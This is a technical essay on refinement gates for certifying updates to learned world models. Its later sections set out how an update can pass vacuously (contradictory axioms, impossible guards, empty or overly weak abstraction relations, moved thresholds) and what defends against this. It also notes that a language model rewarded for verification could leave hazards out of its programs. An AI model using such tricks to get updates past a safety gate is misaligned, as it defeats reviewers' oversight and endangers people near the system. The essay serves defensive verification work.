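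Engineers could force the ranges to nest by keeping only the overlap between the old and new ranges, but this would be a particularly bad way to satisfy a gate. In the example, the overlap between 0–0.0001 and 0–0.000153 is 0–0.0001, so the collision would have no effect on the model.

A better approach is to treat the posterior as part of the system's state. The world model then consists of the candidate theories, the starting probabilities and the rule for revising them, none of which changes when data arrive. The gate compares models only when somebody changes one of these three parts. The verifier certifies a policy that may respond to the data, for example by shortening its runs after a collision. The certificate is only as reliable as the starting probabilities. With a uniform prior and no test data, it would give a risk of 99.9% over 1,000 steps, so the engineers would start from the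 posterior after testing.

If the model must contain explicit ranges and the specification is an upper limit on risk, the gate can compare just the upper ends of the ranges. A 95% range still leaves a 5% chance that the true value lies outside it. For other specifications, the verifier may have to recheck the policy.

A gate can also compare only what is possible and leave the probabilities to the verifier. In *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca (2014) define a relation for properties that hold with probability 1 or with probability above 0. They point out that such properties are robust to errors in the transition probabilities. If a gate required this relation from the old model to the new, an update that raised the collision probability from 0.0001 to 0.000153 would pass, because collisions are possible but not certain in both models.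 An update that reduced the probability to exactly 0 would fail, because collisions would no longer be possible in the new model. The verifier would still have to recalculate the 10% limit after every change to the probabilities.

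## Can refinement be proved between learned world models?

Refinement proofs need models with named variables, such as a gap d, and explicit limits, such as a braking rate of at least 4 m/s². A neural network that has learned to predict its surroundings usually has neither. Researchers can recover parts of a refinement proof for these networks, but their methods so far either work only on small networks or prove something weaker, such as that a policy's average performance will not fall.

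### What a neural network leaves out

A learned world model typically compresses its observations into an internal state, which may be a list of several hundred numbers, and predicts how the list will change. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* notes that people may not be able to see directly what physical information the list retains. Retraining can also rearrange that information, so the distance to the nearest obstacle might be a single number in the old network and a pattern across twenty in the new one. Nobody can then write down an abstraction relation, as a modeller could for the clear and blocked zones.

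Engineers could match a state in the old model to a state in the new one whenever the same history of observations and actions leads to both. But a proof would then have to cover every possible history, which is infeasible when the observations are camera images. They could also train another network to translate between the two state spaces, though a flexible enough translation can make almost any two models appear to match. The old state may also lack information required for the proof, since two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that matters for safety.

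A network also has no explicit set of allowed behaviours. If it predicts a single braking rate, such as 5 m/s², it rules out nearly everything that really happens, while a bell curve around that rate rules out nothing because it gives every rate some probability, including negative ones. Comparing what two models allow is useless in both cases, and one exact probability distribution refines another only if the two are equal. Somebody has to add a margin or a cut-off, and the proof will depend on that choice.

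Training minimises average prediction error, so a network can be badly wrong about rare situations. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which an agent almost never takes the action that leads into a harmful region. The region hardly affects the training loss, so the model can predict a reward of 20 there although all the real rewards are negative, and a policy optimised in that model then goes straight to the region.

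Testing can expose such errors, but only in the states tested, whereas a refinement proof covers all states. At best, sampling can support a claim with a stated probability of being false.

### Turning a network into a finite model

One solution is to extract a finite model from the network and use that in the proof. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, start with a network that takes a state and an action and returns the average next state, to which the model adds random noise of a known size. Their method has three steps:

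1. Divide the region of interest into box-shaped cells.
2. For each cell and action, find simple linear functions that stay below and above the network's output throughout the cell.
3. Use these functions to calculate a lowest and a highest probability of moving from that cell to every other cell.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, an interval model with actions. Adams and colleagues prove that a controller designed on the finite model and used with the network will meet the specification with a probability between the bounds calculated for the finite model. Smaller cells give tighter bounds, so the program keeps splitting the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty.

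A refinement gate could use this method by treating the old *finite model*, not the old network, as the model in force. Engineers would extract a second finite model from the retrained network and check that its intervals lie inside the old ones. If they do, the old finite model allows every behaviour of the new network, so certificates proved on that model also hold for the new network. Engineers never have to compare the two networks directly, and the slack in the old intervals leaves room for retraining. A failed check might mean only that the cells are too large, and splitting them could make the proof succeed.

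This works because the states are physical quantities, such as a car's position and orientation, which mean the same thing before and after retraining. However, it works only for small models. The largest case in Adams and colleagues has five state variables, three actions and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. Its finite model has about 15,000 states, and the calculation took about two hours on a laptop processor. With ten slices per variable, a uniform grid has 100,000 cells for five variables and 10³² for 32 variables. In a three-variable car example, splitting only the important cells reduced the number of states to about a fifth of a uniform grid's, but this approach doesn't reduce the number enough for a model that predicts camera images.

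The bounds also describe only the network's predictions, which may not match the world. If the network has learned only from dry floors, its predictions about wet floors may be wrong, and the finite model may be wrong in the same way.

*Neural Abstractions* (2023) reverses the roles by using a neural network as the simple model of a more complicated one. A learner trains the network on sampled states, and a certifier then tries to prove that it overapproximates the given dynamics everywhere. If the proof fails, the certifier returns a counterexample, which the learner uses to draw more samples. The finished proof is very close to a proof that the given dynamics refine the network. But it needs those dynamics in mathematical form, which engineers lack when they have to learn a model from data.

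### Learning the finite model directly

For larger problems, a network can learn which states to merge. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) train an encoder that assigns each real state to one of finitely many abstract states. They also train a model of how the abstract states change and a simplified policy. A standard verification program can then check the policy on the abstract model.

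They bound the difference between the real environment and the abstract model. Leaving rewards aside, the average difference is at most

γL / (1 − γ)

where L is the average error in predicting the next abstract state, which samples can estimate, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later events less weight. If L is 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 0.099. It limits the error in quantities such as the discounted probability of a collision.

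The average is over the states that one particular policy visits, so a bound of 0.099 allows the model to be completely wrong in states where the vehicle spends 9.9% of its time. Another bound applies to individual pairs of states that share an abstract state, but it multiplies the average bound by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of visits that the policy makes to each state. If each state accounts for one visit in 10,000, the multiplier is 20,000 and the bound is 1,980, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare emergencies, and a new policy that visits different states needs a new estimate.

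For agents with no separate world model to inspect, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) recovers one from their choices. The agent chooses between two goals, one satisfied if a certain transition happens at most r times in n attempts and the other if it happens more often. If the agent switches its choice at r = k, the estimated probability is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), so a switch at 20 out of 100 attempts implies about 0.2. The certification applies to one transition at a time, and only where tests show that the agent is competent at such goals. A gate could compare these estimates before and after retraining without interpreting the agent's internal state, but the estimates reflect the agent's apparent beliefs and are not evidence that those beliefs are true.

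### Ranges estimated from data

Engineers can also skip the network and estimate an interval model from recorded data. They count how often each next state follows a given state and action, and attach a range that contains the true probability with a stated confidence. If an outcome occurred in a fraction p̂ of N independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives the range

p̂ ± √(ln(2/β) / 2N)

where β is the chance that the range misses the true value. With 10,000 trials and β = 0.1%, the range extends about 0.02 on either side.

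These ranges describe the warehouse itself, unlike bounds derived from a network, so they provide statistical evidence of coverage. The refinement check is exact because it only compares two sets of intervals. The only uncertainty is whether the true probabilities lie inside those intervals.

A margin of 0.02 is useless for a collision risk of 0.0001. For rare events, it is better to count steps in which the event did not occur. If the true risk were above 0.0001, the chance of seeing no collision in 69,000 independent steps would be less than 0.1%, so that many collision-free steps justify an upper limit of 0.0001 for one state and action. The five-variable model above has 45,000 combinations of state and action. To keep the chance that *any* of their limits is wrong below 0.1%, each combination needs about 176,000 collision-free steps, or about 8 billion in total. Engineers can need far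 less data if they treat similar states as one, but they then have to justify the similarity.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a related method from reinforcement learning. Classical safe policy improvement keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them, so it certifies the policy rather than the model. This is similar to certifying a vehicle for both wet and dry floors until measurements show which kind it is on, except that the set of models comes from statistics. The existing methods work mainly for problems small enough to list every state, with data on every action.

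### Deep SPI

*Deep SPI*, which its authors presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, extends safe policy improvement to neural networks. The agent learns an encoder, a world model and a policy together. To stop the policy from wandering into regions where the model has no data, each update may change the probability of an action only by a limited factor. Let D be the largest ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. If D is less than 1/γ, Delgrange and colleagues prove that

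real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ

ζ = E · L · (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ))

Here improvement means an increase in the average discounted reward, E is the average length of an episode, and L combines the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states. The proof also assumes that nearby internal states behave similarly.

These conditions are demanding when γ is close to 1. If γ is 0.99, no action may become more than about 1% likelier in a single update. Suppose D is 1.005, episodes last 100 steps and L is only 0.001. Then ζ is about 30, while the most an agent could earn in such an episode, at one unit of reward per step, is about 63. An update that added 25 units of reward in the model would not be guaranteed to help in reality.

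The practical algorithm adapts PPO, a widely used training method, so that the policy gains nothing by moving beyond the limit on D. It doesn't enforce the limit strictly, because that is much harder. The theorem therefore explains the design but doesn't certify each update.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, with the previous action randomly repeated 30% of the time. It scored better overall than PPO and an earlier method that also learned a model, and it predicted the next state more accurately than the earlier method did. When they trained a policy only on trajectories generated by the model, the median score fell below those of the ordinary methods.

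The result most relevant to refinement comes from a small maze. Two of its cells are interchangeable for an agent that always moves right, but moving up earns a large reward in one and a much larger penalty in the other. PPO's network represented both cells identically, so its best option was to always move right, which earned a return of about 4.8. Deep SPI represented the cells differently and earned about 8. A representation that is adequate for the old policy can therefore omit a distinction that a new policy needs to be safe.

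Deep SPI's guarantee concerns a policy's average return. It does not show that a new world model allows only what the old one allowed, and a policy can improve on average while causing rare accidents more often.

### World models written as programs

The abstraction problem largely disappears if the world model is a readable program. Its variables have names, its possible outcomes are explicit, and the proof obligations from the earlier sections apply directly. The differential equations that Fulton and Platzer's library learns from data are a simple example.

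*Foundation World Models* proposes that a large language model write the programs. When an agent meets an unfamiliar part of its environment, the language model drafts a specification and a program in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. A model checker such as Storm, which calculates probabilities by analysing the program's states, checks the program against the specification and can return counterexamples. The language model revises the program, the agent acts on it and collects new observations, and the cycle repeats. In the proposal's example, a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked and gets a new program that routes it around the blockage.

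The proposal also includes rewards derived from logical specifications, verification that continues while the agent learns, and running estimates of how far the model can be trusted in each region. If an agent trained in the main corridor discovered a promising shortcut, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified, because forklifts missing from the model might use it. The goal is to certify both the world model and the policy, but the paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows how large an environment such programs could describe. The paper acknowledges that generated programs may be inconsistent and that repeated verification may be slow.

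A refinement gate could be added to this cycle, and it would be needed because the proposed check compares a program with a specification, not with the program it replaces. A language model that must write a program satisfying "never hits a forklift" can do so by leaving forklifts out. The proposal would also reward the language model during training for successful verification, which could reinforce such omissions unless the reward also depended on how well the programs matched observations. A refinement gate would catch changes that add convenient new behaviour, such as forklifts that always stop in time where the old program let them continue. It would not catch the deletion of forklifts, which is a narrowing update and needs evidence.

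The gate would also reject the update in the robot example if the old program assumed that the corridor was always open. But the failed proof would be easy to understand, because it would show that the old program excluded a blocked corridor. Engineers could then deliberately widen the model to allow one, which is much harder when the difference is somewhere among a million weights.

### Certified weight regions

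Engineers can calculate in advance which changes to a network's weights are acceptable, instead of checking each retrained network. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region around the current weights in which every network meets a requirement, which in their experiments is a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks. Any training method can then be used to update the weights, and a program moves them back into the region if they fall outside it. When the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, the program clips each weight to its limits.

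To certify a box, the program passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Repeating this through every layer gives an output range that holds for all networks in the box, and takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary calculation. The program then enlarges the box as far as it can without violating the requirement.

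The range of possible outputs grows with depth. If ten layers each multiply a signal of 1 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the output can be anything from 0.35 to 2.6. In deep networks, this growth can leave the early layers practically fixed, with room for change only in the layers near the output.

The requirement concerns an average over all possible inputs, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate from N test examples. To certify with confidence 1 − β that the error rate is at most δ, the worst error rate they calculate for the region must satisfy

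measured error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 10,000 examples, a limit of 10% and β = 0.1%, the measured error can be at most 8.1%.

They certified a whole network for handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and one final layer. Their largest cases update only a small part of a network. For photographs, they updated only the classifier at the end of an 18-layer network. For language, they trained a single layer on the frozen outputs of commercial models, including one from OpenAI, and certified its accuracy at detecting hate speech while it adapted to five other datasets. Their method took 43 seconds to train on two handwritten-digit tasks, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

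The guarantee can also restrict updates so much that the model learns little. In one digit experiment, updates inside an ordinary certified region reached only 20% accuracy on the next task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from that task in advance to decide which weights should stay free to change. Someone maintaining a world model rarely has data in advance about the unexpected event that will make the next update necessary.

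This method certifies only network outputs, and only on average. If icy floors make up one test in 1,000, an update could get every icy floor wrong and add just 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. A refinement gate would need a stricter requirement. For a network that takes readings from a floor sensor and returns lower and upper limits on the braking rate, the new limits would have to lie inside the old ones for *every* reading. Passing ranges of readings as well as ranges of weights through the network could prove this without any test data, though the bounds would be looser. Every update in the region would then have a refinement proof in advance.

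Freezing the early layers helps here because the internal state keeps its meaning, so each state can correspond to itself. But if those layers discard the sheen that distinguishes oil from water, changing the later layers cannot recover it.

### Has anyone built such a gate?

No published system appears to apply a refinement gate to a learned world model. The existing methods supply some of the parts, but each would need something more:

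| Method | What its guarantee is about | What a gate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model extracted from a network | The world model, in every state of a region | A comparison with the previous finite model |
| Learned finite model | The world model, on average under one policy | Bounds for every state and every policy |
| Ranges estimated from data | The world model, with a stated confidence | Enough data on every state and action |
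| Deep SPI | The policy's average return | A comparison of the world models themselves |
| Programs written by a language model | Both model and policy, in a proposal without experiments | A working system, and a check against the previous program |
| Certified weight region | Network outputs, on average | A requirement on every state |

The most promising combination today is probably a small explicit model of the quantities that matter for safety, such as gaps and braking rates, alongside a large network that the certificate doesn't depend on. Updates to the small model would need a refinement proof. The network could change freely as long as it only proposed actions and a controller certified on the small model could overrule it. However, the network must not supply the small model's measurements unless somebody separately bounds its errors.

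### The confidence budget

When a gate relies on samples, each update brings another chance of error. Suppose operators want at most a 0.1% chance that any of 100 updates rests on a false statistical claim. By the union bound, the chance that at least one claim is false is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

Pr(at least one false claim) ≤ β₁ + β₂ + … + β₁₀₀

If a total failure chance of 0.1% is split equally over 100 updates, each update may have a failure chance of 0.001%. The bound on the total holds even if the claims are not independent. If every update used the full 0.1%, the bound after 100 updates would be 10%.

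The stricter standard changes the requirements only modestly, because the formulas depend on β only through its logarithm. With 10,000 test examples, the permitted measured error in the weight-region calculation falls from 8.1% to 7.6%. For the 45,000 collision limits, which share each update's 0.001%, the number of clean steps required per combination rises from 176,000 to 222,000.

If nobody knows how many updates there will be, update k can receive 0.1% / (k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 0.1%. The hundredth update still gets about 0.00001%, for which the permitted measured error is 7.2%. A machine-checked comparison of two interval models uses none of the 0.1%. Approximate simulation has a separate running total of how far the models differ, which should not be combined with the chance that a claim about them is false.

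All these figures assume that the test data are independent samples from the conditions in which the system will operate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that this rules out picking convenient test examples. The test data must also be kept separate from the data used to choose the new model, since a model chosen for doing well on a test will usually score better on that test than on new data.

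Representative data are particularly hard to get for an AI system that acts, because its own behaviour affects what it records. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that adapts to a world model's prediction errors while the system runs. The paper's statistical theorem assumes that calibration runs and real runs are exchangeable, which roughly means that nothing systematic distinguishes them. The filter can break this assumption by triggering recovery manoeuvres that never occurred in the calibration data.

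Spreading the budget over many updates also doesn't protect against an error they all share. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that a flawed learned environment can pass its errors to every certification based on it, and argues that validation should come before use. If operators test all 100 updates on recordings from dry days, all the resulting claims may fail on the first wet day.

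People often update a model because conditions have changed, which is also when old data are least likely to be representative. If there is a 1% chance that the data behind an update no longer fit the warehouse, that risk is 1,000 times the 0.001% allowed for sampling error. Collecting more data on dry floors would not reduce that risk, so engineers would do better to measure a few hundred stops in the conditions that prompted the update.

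## How can an update pass the gate through an empty or weak abstraction relation?

A refinement proof can be correct and still establish nothing about the new model. The assumptions may be impossible to satisfy, or the abstraction relation may match the two models' states so loosely that any new behaviour counts as an old one. Whoever proposes an update normally writes both the new model and the relation, so a vacuous refinement like this can result from a typing error as easily as from manipulation. Automated proof search adds to the risk, because a program that tries relations until the checker accepts one will tend to find weak ones, which make the proof easiest.

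### Contradictory axioms and impossible guards

An update can pass the gate if its axioms contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. In Event-B, every proof obligation may assume the axioms about a model's constants, and nobody has to prove those axioms. Suppose one team has written an axiom that braking never falls below 4 m/s², and another team, after surveying the floor, adds one that it falls to 2.5 m/s² near the loading door. If somebody merges the two sets without deleting the old axiom, a theorem prover can derive that 2.5 is at least 4, and from that anything else, including that the zone is clear at every distance. It can then prove guard strengthening, simulation, enabledness and convergence for any events, and the new certificate passes too because the verifier uses the same axioms.

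Contradictory invariants are less dangerous because Event-B requires the initial state to satisfy the invariants, and no state can satisfy contradictory ones. They would make every later step provable, since the assumptions of a refinement proof include the invariants of both machines, according to the Rodin Handbook.

A guard can be impossible to satisfy without this being obvious. The event "obstruct", in which something comes too close, has the guard d ≥ 125, with d in decimetres. Suppose the warehouse is 60 m long, so d never exceeds 600, and somebody enters the guard in millimetres as d ≥ 12,500. The event can then never occur, just as if the guard were "false", and the change still passes the guard-strengthening check.

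### Magic

An event that can never occur is an example of "magic", the program that satisfies every postcondition Q. Since wp(magic, Q) is always true, wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(magic, Q) holds for every program S, which means that magic refines every program. *Angelic Processes* (2015) calls it "miracle" and places it at the top of the refinement order, opposite "abort", which guarantees nothing. No computer can run magic, but it is useful as an intermediate step in calculations.

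Programmers have some protection against magic because they eventually have to turn the design into code, which can't be done with magic. No one builds a warehouse from its world model, so magic can stay in the model indefinitely. It can also affect only part of the model. If the braking rate on wet floors must be at least 4 and at most 2.5, braking there has no possible result, and the verifier will accept it at any distance. The formal definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows a world model to return an empty set of distributions, which makes every statement about "all distributions in the set" true.

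Magic is also hard to remove. *Theory of Programs* (2015) calls a program feasible if it has at least one result wherever its precondition holds, and proves that a specification with a feasible refinement must itself be feasible. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) states the same theorem, which implies that no feasible model refines an infeasible one. Once a gate has accepted a world model in which braking on wet floors has no result, it will reject every later model that corrects the error by supplying one.

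### Relations that link nothing, or link everything to one state

Most refinement obligations apply only when a new state corresponds to an old one, so if the relation links no states, every step of every model passes. Event-B and the B method prevent this by also requiring each new starting state to correspond to an old one, which a gate that checked only the steps would not do.

An abstraction relation can also link every new state to the same harmless old state. In the clear-or-blocked example, such a relation would count the zone as clear at every distance. The old event "proceed" can occur whenever the zone is clear, and leaves it clear. Any new event therefore refines "proceed", including one in which the vehicle drives forward with the obstacle half a metre away. The modeller doesn't need to add events that refine skip, so requiring convergence proofs wouldn't prevent this.

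Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a sound abstraction allows both an empty relation and a weak one. It requires that every result of stepping the detailed system and then translating can also be reached by translating first and then stepping the abstract system.

- If the relation gives every detailed state an empty set of abstract states, neither route produces anything, so the condition holds for any two systems.
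- If it sends every detailed state to "safe", and "safe" always leads to "safe", both routes predict "safe" with certainty. The condition holds even if the detailed system collides at every step.

A relation that leaves out only some states is worse than an empty one because it is harder to notice. Suppose every state except the collision state has an abstract counterpart. The translation needs an abstract state for each possible outcome, so it cannot translate the outcomes of a state where a collision has even a 0.0001 probability. On the natural reading of the definition, the first route then produces no distributions, and the condition holds trivially at exactly the states where a collision can happen.

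Requiring the relation to map every detailed state to at least one abstract state would exclude empty relations but still allow one that maps every detailed state to "safe". Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that a world model describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification, which rules out an abstract model whose only state is "safe". But adding a "collision" state would satisfy that request even if the relation never maps any detailed state to it.

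### Moving the threshold

With the original threshold of 12.5 m for a clear zone, a guard of d ≥ 10 on "proceed" failed at 11 m. Now leave that guard alone and change the relation:

zone = clear if and only if d ≥ 10

At 11 m the zone is now clear, so the guard that failed before now passes. One obligation still fails, because a 2 m step from 10 m ends at 8 m, which counts as blocked. Lowering the threshold to 8 m fixes this. If the modeller also changes 12.5 to 8 in "obstruct" and "remove", and lets obstacles roll closer from 9 m, every obligation holds. The new proof differs from the old one only in its numbers, and it would work equally well for a threshold of 1 m.

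The vehicle still never proceeds into a blocked zone, as the old certificate guaranteed. But it can now be 8 m from an obstacle while travelling at 10 m/s, and from there it will hit the obstacle at every braking rate in the old braking model. The impact speed ranges from 2 m/s with the strongest braking to 6 m/s with the weakest.

This is probably the most dangerous of the faults described here, because nothing in the proof is empty. Every event can occur, every state has a counterpart, and the prover uses every assumption. The old model contains no distances. The 12.5 m existed only in the relation, so comparing the two models cannot show that 8 m is wrong.

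### States in which no action is available

Feedback refinement, which lets an old controller run unchanged on a new model, also has a loophole. Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017), in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis*, use it to design controllers for large systems by splitting the systems into parts, with temperature control in an eight-room building as their example. Their condition applies to every action that the abstract model makes available in a state, so, as they note in one of their proofs, it is "trivially satisfied" when there are no such actions. This does no harm in their method, because they also prove that the combined controller has an action.

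An update can pass the gate with an abstraction relation too weak to guarantee anything useful. Suppose the old vehicle model includes a state called "parked" in which no actions are available, and an update links every distance in the new model to "parked". Every new state then has an old counterpart, and every condition on actions and responses holds because there are no actions to check. The theorem that every old controller carries over still applies, but an old controller does nothing in "parked", so the theorem guarantees nothing about a moving vehicle.

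### Flexible relations between learned models

Weak relations are a particular problem for neural networks, where a program has to search for the relation. The problem has come up in causal abstraction, a method of testing whether a network works like a given algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if they swapped the corresponding variable. A function called an alignment map determines which part to copy, so it serves as the abstraction relation.

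Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network under such swaps, provided that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do;
- every layer of the network retains enough information to identify the input;
- in every layer, some internal state produces each possible output;
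- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the internal state identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can look up the answer the algorithm would have given and choose an internal state that produces it. The map itself then implements the algorithm. The proof shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

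Their experiments show that training can find maps of this kind. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to detect when both pairs matched or neither did. Linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. Flexible maps were nearly perfect in every layer, and they also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. One proposed algorithm, which just copied the first vector, stayed near 50% under every map, apparently because even the flexible maps were too small for it.

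In the other main task, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, and also with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly throughout training. Accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. The flexible map failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data, so testing on unfamiliar cases gives some protection.

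Restricting the map to linear functions gives less protection than these results suggest. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. They invented a nonsensical grammar rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A slightly extended rotation map made a language model appear to follow this rule. The model recorded the subject's gender and had a way of making verbs plural, and the map connected the two.

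The researchers found a more plausible false match in two-digit addition. A linear map appeared to locate the carried 1 in two dimensions of the internal state of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Swapping the supposed carry changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model hardly needed them for addition, though it might have compensated for the loss in some other way. In a learned braking model, a map could likewise join a record of whether the floor is wet to an unrelated control over the predicted stopping distance, making the model appear to have taken wet floors into account.

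### Checking that the new model is not empty

The defences that take the least work examine only the new model. Feasibility checks reject events with no possible result, and for a world model they should also reject an empty set of distributions. Meyer and Dimarogonas build such a check into their algorithm, which computes where one part of a system can go next and discards outcomes that conflict with the assumptions made about the other parts. If no outcomes remain, the action will fail whatever the other parts do. The empty set lies inside every target region, so a containment test alone would approve that action. Their algorithm accepts an action only if the set is non-empty and lies inside the target.

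But feasibility must itself be proved from the axioms, so contradictory axioms make it provable too. Proving feasibility also doesn't check the guards. The mistyped "obstruct" guard happens to fail the relative deadlock-freeness test, because at 13 m the new vehicle can't proceed, no obstacle can roll closer and no other event can occur. Adding a "wait" event that leaves the distance unchanged would hide the fault from this test, and the modeller could present waiting in a clear zone as a case of "proceed". The stricter enabledness obligation would still catch the fault, as long as "wait" isn't listed as an acceptable substitute for "obstruct".

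Vacuity detection comes from model checking, in which a program examines every state of a model. The standard example of a formula that holds vacuously is "every request is eventually granted", which is true of a system that never makes a request. To detect vacuity, the program changes one part of a formula that holds and checks the formula again. If no change to that part affects the result, the formula holds vacuously.

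For a refinement proof, the corresponding test tries to prove "false" from each obligation's assumptions. A successful proof exposes contradictory axioms, impossible guards or empty relations. Because a failed attempt doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent, a gate should also require a state in which they all hold, and preferably a run that reaches it. If the limit on d were also missing, an obstacle 2 km away would satisfy the mistyped guard, but no run in a 60 m warehouse would reach that state.

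Another test removes one assumption at a time and checks whether the proof still works. In the honest example, the proof that the zone is clear depends on the guard of "proceed". If every distance counts as clear, the proof works without the guard, which should make a reviewer suspicious. The test produces some false alarms, because honest proofs also contain unused assumptions. It does not detect the moved threshold, because that proof also depends on the guard.

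### Checking the relation

A gate can require every reachable state of the new model to have a counterpart in the old one. Event-B's obligations already imply this, since the initial state has a counterpart and each step preserves the correspondence. When the system is already running, the "initial" states must include every position the vehicle could be in when the new model takes effect. Checking only reachable states can also miss collisions, because if the update removes the event that leads to them, collision states become unreachable in the new model and need no counterpart. Requiring a counterpart for every state the new model can describe is safer, though it still allows the relation that maps every distance to "clear".

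Causal abstraction adds a requirement in the other direction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a standard definition under which each variable of the simpler model has its own block of variables in the detailed one, and every value of the simpler variable has something that maps to it. Under this rule, some distance would have to count as blocked, but a threshold of 0.1 m would be enough, so the rule stops only the crudest cases. It would also reject legitimate updates that remove an old state.

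Limits on the relation's complexity are meant to rule out overly flexible maps between networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps that cannot amplify a signal. Such limits would exclude the deep maps that matched untrained language models. They don't reliably exclude parasitic connections, since Sutter and colleagues prove a version of their *Parasite Features* result even for rotations, under stricter conditions. They also don't exclude the warehouse examples, because "everything is clear" is about as simple as a relation can be, and a threshold of 8 m is no more complex than one of 12.5 m. A strict limit may also reject a correct relation between two networks that store the same distance in very different ways.

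### Fixing what people can observe

The strongest defence is to fix the meaning of certain quantities before anyone proposes an update. Suppose both models record the gap in metres, the speed, and whether the vehicle has touched anything, and the relation may link two states only if they agree on all three. Suppose also that the relation links every new initial state to an old one and that every step obligation holds. Then for every run of the new model, the old model has a run with the same sequence of values for these three quantities, apart from pauses where a new event refines skip. So if the old model satisfies a rule such as "the vehicle never touches anything", the new model does too, however the relation treats the rest of the state.

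A meaningless internal relation is less of a problem for refinement than for causal abstraction. In the 2025 experiments, Sutter and colleagues also fixed the inputs and outputs, but the matches were still meaningless because the question was how the network reached its outputs. A gate only has to establish what the new model allows to happen. If the observable quantities are fixed and the proof covers every state, the internal relation is just a tool for constructing the proof. This argument doesn't apply if engineers only test the relation on samples.

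In the clear-or-blocked example, the old model contains no distances, so the certificate has to include the definition of "clear". It could give the figure of 12.5 m, but it would be better to give the reason for that figure, which is that a zone is clear if the vehicle can stop within it at the weakest braking in the braking model. A proof checker could then detect that 8 m is wrong.

Fixed observables do not reveal missing behaviour. If the new model's "obstruct" event has a guard that can never be true, the event never occurs, and the runs that remain all agree with the old model. Fixed observables also protect only what is on the list, so a load can overheat unnoticed if nobody included its temperature. Some definitions are hard to keep fixed. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to use neural networks for concepts that are hard to define, such as what counts as a person. If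 engineers retrain that network along with the world model, the meaning of "never hits a person" can change without anyone editing the specification.

### Test updates that the gate must reject

Software testers sometimes put deliberate errors into a program to find out whether their tests catch them. A gate can do the same with a proposed relation. Before accepting the real update, it tries the relation on altered models that are known to be unsafe, and if any of them passes, it refuses the relation. Each test below alters one event, and the table shows whether that event passes under three relations:

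| Unsafe test update | Clear from 12.5 m | Always clear | Clear from 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle proceeds from 5 m | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| The vehicle proceeds from 11 m | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| An obstacle rolls from 13 m to 12 m, as a new event | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

Any of the three tests would expose the relation under which everything counts as clear. They would also expose contradictory axioms, since those make every update pass. Only tests close to the true limit reveal the moved threshold, so testing only the obvious case of 5 m would miss it. Somebody therefore has to estimate the limit from the brakes' performance, not from the proposed relation.

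These tests cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. A modeller or search program with access to the tests could also fit a relation to them, for example by leaving the threshold at 12.5 m everywhere except in one aisle. Choosing the tests after the proposer has submitted the relation makes this harder. Deletions need separate treatment. An ordinary refinement gate accepts the removal of "obstruct" by design, so a test that checks that the removal is rejected will fail until the gate also requires enabledness or evidence.

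### Who approves the relation?

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a method for evaluating claims about the insides of networks, treats the maps between two models as part of the explanation under evaluation. A gate should treat the abstraction relation the same way. Reviewers would approve the relation, the axioms and the definitions of observable quantities separately from the new model, and the proposer could not change any of them afterwards to make a failing proof succeed. An AI system could still suggest a relation, but reviewers would have to approve it in the same way.

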